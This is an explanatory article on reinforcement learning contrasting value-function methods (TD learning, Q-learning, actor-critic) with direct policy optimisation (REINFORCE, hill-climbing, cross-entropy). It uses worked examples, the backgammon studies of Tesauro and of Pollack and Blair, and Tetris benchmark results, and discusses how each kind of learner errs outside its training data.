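# Learning value functions versus optimising expected reward directly, and errors outside the training data

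## Two ways of learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from reward, a number that scores what has just happened. A game-playing program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A delivery robot might lose a point for every second on the road. The system has to learn from these rewards alone, because nobody shows it the right action, and a reward often arrives long after the actions that led to it.

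There are two broad ways to learn from reward. A system can estimate how much reward will follow from each situation or action, then use those estimates to choose what to do. Or it can adjust its behaviour directly to raise average reward, without keeping such estimates. Many working systems combine the two methods, and biological evolution arguably resembles the second.

The difference matters when a trained system meets a situation that its training never covered. Both kinds of learner will produce some action, but they have learned different things to base it on, and they go wrong in different ways.

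### States, actions and a two-step example

The *state* is whatever information about its situation the learner has when it chooses, such as the position on a chessboard. An *action* is one of the choices open to it there. After each action the environment supplies a reward and a new state, and an *episode* is one run of this loop from start to finish. The *return* is the total reward from some moment to the end of the episode. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t is

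Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward for the action at step t. A *policy*, π for short, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is often a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

An example task has two states, S and M. Every episode starts in S. The action Left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Right gives no reward and leads to M, where A gives 3, B gives 0, and either action ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The best plan is Right and then A, for a return of 3, but a learner that starts from scratch does not know these numbers.

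If the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in both states, half of all episodes go Left and collect 1, a quarter collect 3 and a quarter collect 0. The average return, 1.25, is the policy's *expected reward*, J(θ), a single number for the whole policy.

The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the learner follows a given policy from there on. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the coin-flipping policy, V(M) = 1.5 and V(S) = 1.25, while Q(S, Left) = 1 and Q(S, Right) = 1.5. So Right is the better choice even though it gives no immediate reward. These values depend on the policy as well as the task. Q(S, Right) would be 0 if the learner always picked B in M, and 3 if it always picked A.

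Q has a practical advantage over V. Knowing that M is worth 1.5 helps a learner in S only if it also knows that Right leads to M, which already requires a small model of the environment. Q(S, Right) gives the value of the action directly, so the learner doesn't need that model.

### The Bellman equation

Everything that the learner collects from step t onwards consists of the next reward plus everything from step t + 1 onwards, discounted once:

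Gₜ = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁

Averaging both sides over what the policy may do and how the environment may respond gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the approach in the 1950s:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ Vπ(s′) ]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s brings reward r and next state s′, and the inner sum runs over all such outcomes. The value of a state is the average reward for the next action plus the average discounted value of the next state. In the example, V(S) = ½ × 1 + ½ × V(M) = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, the same as from counting whole episodes.

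A second version describes the best possible behaviour. It replaces the average over the next action by a maximum:

Q*(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Q*(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting as well as the task allows. A learner that had Q* could behave perfectly by picking the action with the highest value in each state. It would need no look-ahead, because the values already include future reward. In the example, Q*(S, Right) is 3 and Q*(S, Left) is 1.

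Both equations contain p, which the learner does not have. Value-learning methods get round this by putting samples of experience in its place.

### Learning values from experience

The obvious way to estimate V(s) is to run many episodes and average the returns that followed s. This is the Monte Carlo method, and it has to wait for each episode to end. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* waits for one step only. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts the estimate for s a fraction α of the way (the learning rate) towards the reward plus the current estimate for s′:

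V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

TD learning updates one estimate using another, and it often makes better use of the same data than Monte Carlo does. Suppose the learner flips coins as before, and its records hold one episode that went Right and then B, for a return of 0, and three episodes that started in M and paid 3, 3 and 0. Monte Carlo has only one return after Right to average, so it puts Q(S, Right) at 0. TD learning, run over the same records until it settles, estimates M at 1.5, the average over its four visits, and uses that figure for Q(S, Right), which is the correct value. Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, explain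 that Monte Carlo averages over the trajectories that actually happened, while TD learning averages over every path that can be made by joining pieces of those trajectories where they cross.

*Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same idea to the second Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Every entry starts at zero, α = 0.5, and the learner goes Right and then A on each pass. On the first pass, Right gives a reward of 0 and leads to M, where the highest estimate is still 0, so Q(S, Right) stays at 0. A then gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, so Q(M, A) moves halfway to 3, reaching 1.5. On the second pass, Right again gives no reward, but the highest estimate in M is now 1.5, so Q(S, Right) moves halfway to that, reaching 0.75. Q(M, A) then rises from 1.5 to 2.25. Two more passes raise both estimates in the same way.

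| Pass over Right, then A | Q(S, Right) | Q(M, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 2.0625 | 2.8125 |

Both columns approach 3, the earlier action lagging behind the later one. The reward travels backwards through the table one step per pass.

The maximum in the update lets Q-learning use records of a worse policy to estimate what the best policy would earn, so its users can keep feeding it old data. Suppose that on the third pass the learner goes Right and then picks B as an experiment. Q-learning still moves Q(S, Right) towards 2.25, the best estimate in M, which raises it to 1.5. Sarsa, a related method, builds its target from the action that the learner actually takes next, so it would move the same entry towards Q(M, B) = 0, which lowers it to 0.375. Stanford's lecture slides *Q learning* list this reuse of data among the method's advantages,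 along with its need for less experience than methods that learn only from their current policy. They say its disadvantages include that it needs many tricks to work and that values may be harder to learn than a policy.

Taking the maximum also biases value estimates upwards. Greydanus and Olah give the example of someone who plays a hundred slot machines at a casino and hits the jackpot on number 43. A Q-learner would value the casino by its best machine, and so at the jackpot, even though the win was luck. Whenever estimates are noisy, the highest is likely to be one that is too high. Double Q-learning remedies this by keeping two sets of estimates from separate experience, choosing the best action with one set and taking that action's value from the other.

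### Why Q-learning is not gradient descent on expected reward

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. Gradient ascent takes small steps in that direction, and gradient descent takes small steps in the opposite direction. Q-learning does not perform gradient ascent on J(θ) or gradient descent on its negative, although it often ends with a policy that earns a lot of reward.

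The update does not use J. It is meant to reduce a prediction error, and better predictions do not always bring better behaviour along the way. After two passes the table holds 0.75 for Right and 0 for the untried Left, so a learner that picks the highest value goes Right, then A, and earns 3. If it then tries Left three times, Q(S, Left) rises through 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.875, close to its true value of 1. The table as a whole is now more accurate, but the learner earns only 1 because Left has the highest value in S. One more pass through Right would correct this, but small exact steps up the gradient of J would never have reduced the reward from 3 to 1. When the learner always picks the highest value, J also does not change smoothly with the table. It stays at 1 while Q(S, Right) rises towards 0.875, then jumps to 3 when the entry passes that value.

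The gap persists even after long training in cliff walking, a textbook grid task. The learner has to walk from one corner to another beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. One time in ten, the learner picks its action at random. Q-learning learns the correct values for the shortest route, which runs along the edge. Sarsa's values take the random moves into account, so it learns a detour further from the edge. As long as the random moves continue, Sarsa collects more reward, because Q-learning's route is the best one for a learner that makes no random moves, while J measures the reward collected with them.

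One can set J aside and ask whether Q-learning at least descends on its own prediction error. Suppose that a network with parameters w computes Q. The squared error on one transition is

L(w) = ½ [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w) ]²

The parameters occur twice, in the prediction and in the target. With δ for the quantity in brackets, true gradient descent would change w by

α δ [ ∇Q(s, a; w) − γ ∇ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w) ]

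Q-learning uses only the first term, α δ ∇Q(s, a; w). It treats the target as a constant, although the target changes whenever w changes. Researchers call this a semi-gradient update. Fitted Q-iteration is the version of Q-learning that fits a network to batches of stored transitions. On their slide about it, the Stanford lecturers warn, "This is not a gradient descent algorithm!"

Leaving out the second term holds the target fixed, so information about reward passes from later states to earlier ones, as it should. On the second pass of the example, the error at Right was 1.5. Full gradient descent would have closed that gap by changing both values, raising Q(S, Right) to 0.75 and lowering Q(M, A) from 1.5 to 0.75, even though A gives a reward of 3.

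The cost is a loss of guarantees. With a table, with every action tried again and again, and with a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, Q-learning provably converges to Q*. When states share parameters it may not. Suppose a single parameter w gives one state the value w and its successor the value 2w, all rewards are zero, and γ = 0.99. The TD update for the first state is then

w ← w + α (0.99 × 2w − w) = w (1 + 0.98 α)

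and repeating it drives w to infinity, although w = 0 would be exactly right. Ordinary experience would usually hold this in check, because the learner would go on to visit the second state and correct the value there. Data from some other policy may visit the two states in different proportions, and then nothing need stop the growth. Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task in which every reward is zero, diverges in this way at any positive learning rate.

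### Changing the policy directly

Methods of the second pattern try to find the gradient of J(θ). This is difficult because θ affects J through both the actions the policy picks and the states those actions lead to, and the learner has no formula for the environment. The log-derivative trick removes this problem.

Let τ stand for a whole episode, R(τ) for its return and P(τ; θ) for its probability under the policy. Then

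J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

with the sum over all possible episodes, and the gradient is Σ ∇P(τ; θ) R(τ). A learner cannot estimate that sum by running episodes, because the weights ∇P are not probabilities. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P = P ∇ log P, and

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇ log P(τ; θ)

This is an average over episodes, and a learner can sample it by acting. The probability of an episode is a long product: for each step, the policy's probability of the action times the environment's probability of what followed. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ. The environment's terms drop out when one takes the gradient, so nobody needs to know them. One last simplification uses the fact that an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. Each action then needs only the return from its own step onwards, and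 with γ = 1 the result is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

where E stands for the average over episodes. This direction is the *policy gradient*. REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, runs an episode and then changes θ by α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) for each step of it. Every action that the learner took becomes more likely in proportion to the return that came after it.

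In the example, each action in each state has a preference h, and the softmax rule makes the action's probability proportional to e to the power h. With all preferences at zero, each action has a probability of 0.5, and J is 1.25. The gradient of log π with respect to the chosen action's preference is 1 minus that action's probability, or +0.5 here. With respect to the other action's preference, it is minus the other action's probability, or −0.5. If the first episode goes Right and then A, the return from both steps is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the preference for Right rises by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and that for Left falls by 0.15. The preferences for A and B change by the same amounts, with A rising and B falling. The resulting difference of 0.3 in each state gives Right and A a probability of about 0.574 each. The new expected reward is 0.426 × 1 + 0.574 × 0.574 × 3, or about 1.42.

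After one episode, REINFORCE has changed both probabilities without storing an estimate of the value of Right or M. Q-learning's first pass stored Q(M, A) = 1.5 but left the choice in S unchanged.

That episode was lucky. If the first episode had gone Left, the return of 1 would have raised the probability of Left to about 0.525, and J would have fallen to 1.24. The sampled gradient is correct only on average. For the preference for Right, it is −0.5 after Left, +1.5 after Right and A, and 0 after Right and B. Weighted by how often these episodes occur, the mean is 0.125, which is exactly the slope of J. Single samples vary widely around this mean, so a learner may need a great many episodes to average out the variation. The episodes must also come from the current policy, because averaging over episodes stored from an earlier policy gives the slope at that policy's θ.

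Some tasks suit this pattern better. In one example, a corridor has three states, each step gives a reward of −1, the middle state swaps the effects of left and right, and the learner cannot tell the states apart. A value learner that takes its top-rated action except for one random choice in ten can settle on going mostly right, with an expected return of about −44, or mostly left, with about −82. The best policy goes right with probability 0.59 and averages −11.6. A policy-gradient method can reach that probability because it adjusts the action probabilities themselves.

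Researchers disagree about whether such methods really do without values. Lior Fox and Yonatan Loewenstein, two neuroscientists who study models of animal behaviour, argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) that they do not. They point out that the return Gₜ in the REINFORCE update is by definition a one-sample estimate of Q, and that the immediate reward cannot replace it. The example supports this, because Left earns an immediate reward of 1 in state S and Right earns 0, so a policy trained on immediate rewards drifts towards Left and ends at J = 1. The return and the immediate reward are the same only in tasks with a single step, as in many behavioural experiments. On this account, the two families differ in how long they keep the estimate. Value learners keep theirs from one episode to the next and use it to choose actions, while REINFORCE computes a return, uses it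 once and discards it.

Their point about learning is correct, but the difference in lifespan matters more than the shared name suggests. A return measures something that happened, so it cannot be wrong about states the learner has not visited. A stored value function is a prediction that the learner can apply to any state, including unvisited ones, where it can be wrong.

### Actor-critic methods

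The standard way to reduce the scatter in REINFORCE's samples is to subtract a baseline from each return. If the baseline does not depend on the action, the average gradient stays the same, because the action probabilities always sum to one and any push common to all the actions cancels. The natural baseline is the value function, V(s). In the example V(S) is 1.25, so a Left episode counts as 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 and makes Left slightly less likely, as it should. The three samples for the preference for Right become 0.125, 0.875 and −0.625. Their mean is still 0.125, but their variance falls from 0.67 to 0.28.

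In *actor-critic* methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned value function. The update replaces the measured return with the critic's TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). If the critic is exact, going Right in S gives 0 + 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25 whatever happens later in M, and going Left gives −0.25. Both actions give a sampled gradient of 0.125, so the gradient at S no longer varies between samples.

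Errors in the critic's values carry over into the actor's updates. At the start of training, when V(S) and V(M) are zero, Left has a TD error of 1 and Right has a TD error of 0, so the average gradient for Right is −0.25, while the true gradient is +0.125. The policy moves in the wrong direction until the critic has learned M's value. This bias comes only from bootstrapping. An inaccurate baseline on its own adds variance to the gradient estimate but doesn't change its mean.

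Actor-critic methods therefore fall between the two patterns. Their policy has its own parameters and follows an estimate of the policy gradient, but part of that estimate comes from a value function trained by TD. Fox and Loewenstein apply the term to every method, describing REINFORCE as an actor with a critic that is discarded after use, and Q-learning as a critic whose actor picks the action with the highest estimated value.

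### Two uses of "model-free"

Neither learner in the example estimated p, the rule by which the environment responds to actions. Methods that don't use such a model are called *model-free*, and the term usually covers both patterns. Fox and Loewenstein divide model-free algorithms into value-based and policy-gradient families. A chart in MIT lecture slides, credited to OpenAI's teaching site Spinning Up, also lists policy optimisation and Q-learning as model-free. Martin (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at a university in Barcelona, remarks that the setting is still model-free when moving from value functions to direct policy search.

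Some writers use "model-free" more narrowly. A commenter on Soares's LessWrong post *A central AI alignment problem* reserves it for systems that train a network to estimate V or Q, and so denies that evolution is model-free reinforcement learning, since evolution selects genotypes by their reproductive success. By the common definition this is a mistake, because optimising expected reward without learned values or a model is also model-free. The commenter had in mind a real difference between learning values and optimising directly, but the term "model-free" does not mark it.

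### Three things that may be extrapolated

A table holds no information about a state the learner has never visited, because the entry for that state still has its initial number. A neural network gives an output for any input, and it extrapolates when the input lies outside the training data. In reinforcement learning, the network may compute a reward, a value or a policy.

Suppose that after training on S and M, the learner encounters a new state, N, which looks just like M to a network. In N, however, action A gives a reward of −5 and B gives 2. Any kind of learner will probably pick A, but the reason for the mistake and the chance of correcting it depend on the kind of learner.

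The reward function itself may be wrong. So far the environment has supplied the rewards, but for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for success, so engineers train a *reward model* on human judgements to supply them. If that model scores A in N at 3 because A in M deserved 3, further practice in N only reinforces the mistake. This affects both ways of learning, since both take the reward as given. The Stanford slides give an example from language models, where a reward model trained only on natural text may fail to give low scores to unnatural text. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, β log(p_RL / p_PT), where p_RL and p_PT are the probabilities of the text under the model being trained and the original model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as the model being trained comes to favour text that the original would rarely have produced.

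The value function can be wrong even when the reward is correct. A network that has learned Q(M, A) = 3 will put Q(N, A) near 3 as well. If the learner is still learning and tries A in N, it receives a reward of −5, and the TD error of about −8 exposes the mistake. Until then, bootstrapping can spread the wrong estimate to every state that leads to N. The same can happen with an action that never appears in the data. Greydanus and Olah show the effect on a grid with a long barrier across it. Their function approximator treats states as similar when they are close in a straight line, so it confuses states on opposite sides of the barrier. Monte Carlo and TD learning both make bad updates as a result, but TD learning amplifies the errors dramatically.

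A policy that picks A in N doesn't predict A's return, so there is no prediction to compare with the −5. The low return makes A less likely over the following episodes if training continues, but otherwise the policy keeps choosing A. An actor-critic system usually makes no such prediction either once it is in use, because acting requires only the actor and its operators can discard the critic. Any errors the critic made during training will already have affected the policy.

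## Backgammon and Tetris: the same players trained both ways

Both kinds of learner can find the best plan on the two-step task with states S and M. Backgammon and Tetris are far harder, and researchers have trained players of nearly the same design both ways in each game. In backgammon, the network that learned values became the stronger player. But in Tetris, a player found by searching directly over the weights of a simple scoring rule cleared nearly ninety times as many lines as one trained by value learning with the same description of the board.

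In both games, the player is a scoring function. The program lists the legal moves, scores the position each would produce, and plays the highest-scoring move. It has the rules of the game built in, and acting on V requires no other model. Training sets the scoring function's weights, and the meaning of the score depends on the training method.

### Learning the chance of winning at backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player can hit a lone enemy piece and send it back to the start, or build blocks that hold the enemy up. The first player to take all their own pieces off the board wins.

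Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained neural networks at IBM to play the game by TD learning. A network received 198 numbers describing the position, mostly how many pieces of each side stood on each point. These fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units, and an output unit estimated the probability that White would win. (The networks for the full game had further outputs for gammons, which are wins that count double.)

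The network played both sides, taking the move with the highest estimate for White and the lowest for Black. With Pₜ for its estimate at step t, each move changed the weights w by

Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ

where the sum runs over all the positions so far. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, with no reward until the game ends. After the last move the result, 1 if White won and 0 if Black did, takes the place of Pₜ₊₁. The parameter λ, which was 0.7 here, lets an error correct earlier estimates as well. If a lucky roll lifts the estimate from 0.55 to 0.65, the error of 0.10 acts at full strength on the position before the roll, at 70% on the one before that, and at 49% on the next one back.

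The weights started at random, and random players can take several thousand moves to finish a game that takes people 50 or 60. Even so, after 200,000 games against itself, a TD network with 40 hidden units won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. The best network that Tesauro trained to imitate a human expert, on more than 15,000 positions, won 59.4%. It also copied the expert's blocking style, which often led to complex positions that it could not evaluate properly. The TD network, by contrast, learned from the positions that its own style produced.

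*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described TD-Gammon, a stronger program with hand-designed features and a short look-ahead. Its latest version at the time lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

### Hill-climbing on the same game

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University doubted that TD learning deserved most of the credit. In 1998 Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, reported on a network with almost the same inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, which they trained without any value estimates. All the weights started at zero, and each generation of the search went as follows:

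1. Copy the current champion and add random noise to every weight, typically about 0.05.
2. Play the mutant against the champion in pairs of games. Both games in a pair use the same dice rolls, but the other player goes first.
3. If the mutant wins at least three games out of four, move the champion 5% of the way towards it: champion ← 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × mutant.
4. Otherwise, leave the champion as it is.

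The paired dice and the small step limit the effects of luck. In an earlier version, any mutant that won more than half its games replaced the champion outright, and the players improved rapidly but then became mediocre. It can take hundreds of games to tell which of two similar networks is better. If every game were an independent toss-up, a mutant no better than the champion would still win at least three out of four 31% of the time. Sharing the dice removes some of this luck, since two identical networks would always split a pair. When a mutant still wins by luck, the 5% step changes a typical weight by only 0.0025, so the champion keeps making most of the same moves.

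Pollack and Blair also had to raise the win threshold as training went on. Over 20,000 generations, the champion's win rate against Pubeval, a moderately good public program, rose from zero to about a third, then began to slip. Meanwhile, mutants were succeeding more often, which the researchers had not expected. Small changes to a good player's weights leave most of its decisions unchanged, so many mutants are almost as good and can win a short match, causing the champion to drift. Under the new "annealing schedule", a mutant had to win five games out of six after generation 10,000 and seven out of eight after generation 70,000. If each game were an independent toss-up, these thresholds would cut a mutant's chance of success to 11% and 3.5%.

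When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule for raising the threshold, only one run produced a competitive player. In the others, the threshold rose before mutants were winning often enough, and progress stalled. They then raised the threshold whenever the mutants' success rate over 1,000 generations passed 15%, and all ten runs produced competitive players.

After 100,000 generations the original player won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and the best player they evolved won about 45%. Pollack and Blair judged this close to the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks. They concluded that TD learning had helped somewhat but was "not essential", and gave more credit to self-play and to backgammon itself. Self-play always supplies an opponent of about the right strength, and in their tests it worked better than training against a fixed opponent. Because of the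 dice, when their player met itself, its chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other, so an early blunder rarely made the rest of the game useless for learning.

Their comparison with Tesauro was indirect, because they did not have his networks and he had never tested them against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998) ran that test over 10,000 games in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*.

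| Training method | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| TD learning | 40 | 60.2% |
| Hill-climbing, usual result | 20 | about 40% |
| Hill-climbing, best result | 20 | about 45% |
| Hill-climbing, best in Tesauro's replication | 20 | 41% |

In the closest comparison, between networks with 20 hidden units, the TD network was clearly better, even though it had learned to play for gammons, which this test did not reward. Tesauro put the gap at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. The TD network had trained on about 100,000 games, while hill-climbing had used at least 200,000, since each of its 100,000 generations took at least two.

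Tesauro's explanation was that hill-climbing had found only a linear solution, in which each feature of the position adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is on the board. In good backgammon, a feature's value has to depend on the rest of the position. Tesauro had earlier given the example of the seventh point from the end of the track, which is valuable early in the game as a block and a landing place but becomes a liability once a player's other pieces are home.

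Hidden units can express such dependence on context because each one passes its input x through the sigmoid curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Near zero, however, this curve is almost the straight line ½ + x/4. At x = 0.2 the curve gives 0.5498 and the line gives 0.55, while at x = 3 they give 0.95 and 1.25. If all the weights are small, every hidden unit stays on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the network computes a nearly linear function.

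Tesauro saw this when he repeated the experiment. His players stopped improving while their weights were still very small. Pubeval used one linear function for the final race and another for the rest of the game, so a network that made proper use of its hidden units should have been able to beat it. The small weights are good evidence about Tesauro's replication but only indirect evidence about the original players, whose weights he did not report. He also left open whether hill-climbing could not find nonlinear structure or just needed far more time.

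There is reason to expect hill climbing to need more time than TD learning, because it gets less information from each game. TD learning produces an error after every move, and the gradient shows how to adjust every weight to reduce that error. In hill climbing, a match only determines whether to accept one random change to the network's 3,980 weights. Even TD networks began with linear concepts, such as the danger of leaving a piece alone on a point, and developed more sophisticated ones only after tens of thousands of games.

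### Why a correct ranking is enough

The hill-climbed network played reasonably well, although its output served only to compare moves and did not estimate anything. The TD networks' outputs did estimate the expected result, but they were typically off by about 10 percentage points, even though two candidate moves often differ by 1 point or less.

Tesauro illustrated how a network can estimate winning chances poorly and still choose the right move. Suppose that two moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 is off by at most 0.004 but picks the worse move, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 makes much larger errors but picks the better move.

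A player that always makes the highest-scoring move uses nothing but the order of the scores. If f is the scoring function and g is any strictly increasing function, then f(x) > f(y) exactly when g(f(x)) > g(f(y)), so f and g(f) choose the same moves. Replacing f by 10f + 3, or by e to the power f, changes every score and no decision. Infinitely many scoring functions therefore produce the best policy, while only one of them equals the expected return. (A softmax policy is different, because multiplying its scores by ten makes its choices less random.)

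With direct search, scores in different states don't need a common scale. In the two-step task, scores of 0 for Left, 0.01 for Right, 7 for A and −50 for B would lead to the best plan, so a direct search could not improve on them. Q-learning would change them, because its target for Right is the highest value in M. Bootstrapping ties the values of successive states together, so they must all be in the same units.

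The freedom to use any correct ranking matters most when the scoring function is too simple to represent the true values. Suppose the score must have the form a + bx, where x is a single feature. One decision offers positions with x = 1 and x = 2, worth 4 and 3. Another offers x = 4 and x = 5, worth 11 and 10. The position with the lower x is better both times, so any negative b chooses correctly, even though a score such as −x is useless as a prediction of the values. But both x and the values are higher in the second decision, so the least-squares fit to all four positions is 1 + 2x. It predicts 3, 5, 9 and 11, which are tolerable estimates, but it chooses the worse position both times.

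TD-Gammon largely avoided this problem because the positions it compared were only one move apart. The network tended to misjudge them all by about the same amount, so, as Tesauro explained, the errors cancelled. This cancellation had limits. In 1992 Tesauro had also trained networks on a simple endgame for which exact winning chances are available. Their prediction error fell throughout training, apart from random fluctuations, but the share of positions in which they found the best move usually peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then declined.

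### Tetris with 22 numbers

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. The player chooses a column and a rotation for each piece. A full row disappears, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Researchers usually give a reward of 1 for each row cleared, so the value of a board is the average number of rows the player will clear from that point on.

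The Tetris grid has about 2²⁰⁰ configurations, far too many for a table. In the 1990s Dimitri Bertsekas and his co-authors introduced a description of the board that many later researchers adopted. Its 22 features are the heights of the ten columns, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, the maximum height, the number of holes and a constant. A board's score is a weighted sum of these features. The constant illustrates the ranking argument, because its weight helps to predict how many lines are still to come but adds the same amount to every placement's score, so it can't affect the choice.

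*Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013) collected the scores that different methods had achieved with these features.

| Method | What it adjusts | Lines per game |
|---|---|---|
| λ-policy iteration | value estimates | 4,000 |
| Linear programming | value estimates | 4,700 |
| Natural policy gradient | the policy, along a gradient | 6,800 |
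| Approximate Newton method | the policy, using slope and curvature | 14,000 |
| Cross-entropy | the policy, by sampling and selection | 350,000 |

λ-policy iteration learns values in rounds. It plays games with the current policy and fits the weights to the returns, with λ setting how far it relies on bootstrapping. It then switches to the policy that picks the placement with the highest estimated value, and starts again.

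Comparing scores from different papers requires some care. Algorta and Şimşek (2019) warn in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* that small changes in how a researcher programs the game can change the results enormously. For example, Thiery and Scherrer (2009) report in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy* that a player whose weights Pierre Dellacherie had tuned by hand cleared about 660,000 lines under the original rules and 5.2 million under the simplified rules that most researchers use. The gap between λ-policy iteration and cross-entropy is much larger than this eightfold difference, at nearly ninetyfold.

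### The cross-entropy method

The score of 350,000 comes from work that Szita and Lőrincz published in 2006. The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and moves it towards those that score well. Szita and Lőrincz left out the constant and searched over the other 21 weights, in these steps:

1. Give every weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100.
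2. Draw 100 sets of weights from these distributions.
3. Play one game with each set and count the lines.
4. Keep the ten sets with the highest scores.
5. Set the mean of each weight to its average among the ten, and its variance to the variance among the ten plus a noise term Z.
6. Return to step 2 with the new distributions.

The method uses only the total score of each game. It does not record which placements led to cleared lines, and the weights don't have to predict anything.

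The noise term turned out to be crucial. The ten winners tend to resemble each other more in every round, so without noise the variance shrinks and the search settles wherever it is. If the winners' variance for some weight is 0.5, the next round draws that weight with a standard deviation of 0.7. Adding Z = 4 to the variance raises the standard deviation to 2.1, so the search keeps trying a wider range of values.

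Szita and Lőrincz tried no noise, constant noise of 4, and noise that fell steadily to zero. Falling noise gave their best player, but they ran each version only once because the experiments took a month in total. Thiery and Scherrer wrote a faster program and ran each version ten times. Without noise, the runs ended between 100 and 3,000 lines. With constant noise, they all ended between 100,000 and 200,000. With falling noise, they ended anywhere from 5,000 to 250,000, so luck probably contributed to the original score of 350,000, which also had an error margin of 37%. Even the constant-noise runs scored at least 25 times as high as λ-policy iteration did.

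### Direct methods can search badly too

Without noise, cross-entropy cleared fewer lines than the 4,000 cleared by λ-policy iteration. Optimising the score directly therefore does not guarantee a good result, and the results of policy gradients on the same features also support this.

Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, found that the ordinary policy gradient performed very poorly on full-size Tetris, and several standard refinements didn't help. The ordinary gradient treats a change of a given size in any parameter as an equally large step, although some parameters barely affect behaviour and others transform it. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix F:

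F(θ)⁻¹ ∇J(θ), where F(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)ᵀ ]

Kakade compares the ordinary and natural gradients on a small task with two states. Staying in the first state earns a reward of 1 per step, staying in the second earns 2, and moving between them earns nothing. The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it. A learner that starts mostly in the first state therefore learns quickly to stay there, visits the second state even less, and remains at an average reward of about 1 for a very long time. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster.

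In Tetris, the natural gradient raised the score to thousands of lines. On a board of half the height, the ordinary gradient eventually caught up, so its problem there was slow learning. But even the natural gradient reached only about a fiftieth of the score that the cross-entropy method achieved with the same features. This is probably because a gradient method uses only the slope at the current policy, while cross-entropy starts with a wide range of players and keeps the best.

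The natural gradient is partly connected to value learning, because Kakade proved that it equals the weights of a least-squares fit to the Q-function using features derived from the policy. In 2011 Wagner therefore grouped it with the value-based methods in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*. Those methods typically scored around 5,000, or 20,000 in one case with a much lower discount factor. Wagner's experiments suggested that they stopped improving early mainly because of numerical instability. If so, the poor scores of value learning in Tetris are partly due to how researchers did the calculations, as well as to the limits of what 22 features can represent.

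### Learning values to train a policy

Gabillon and colleagues suspected that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions. They tested this with classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI), an algorithm that uses value estimates to train a separate policy.

Each round starts from a large sample of boards. For every board the algorithm tries each possible placement and then follows the current policy for a few more pieces. It adds the lines cleared along the way to a learned estimate of the final board's value, which gives an estimate Q̂(s, a) for each placement. It then looks for the policy with the smallest average shortfall over the N boards:

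(1/N) Σₛ [ maxₐ Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, π(s)) ]

A policy that picks the best placement on every board has a shortfall of zero, whatever scores it gives the placements. Each mistake adds to the shortfall in proportion to the reward it loses. The policy therefore only needs to rank placements well, and its ranking has to be most reliable on boards where a poor choice would lose the most reward.

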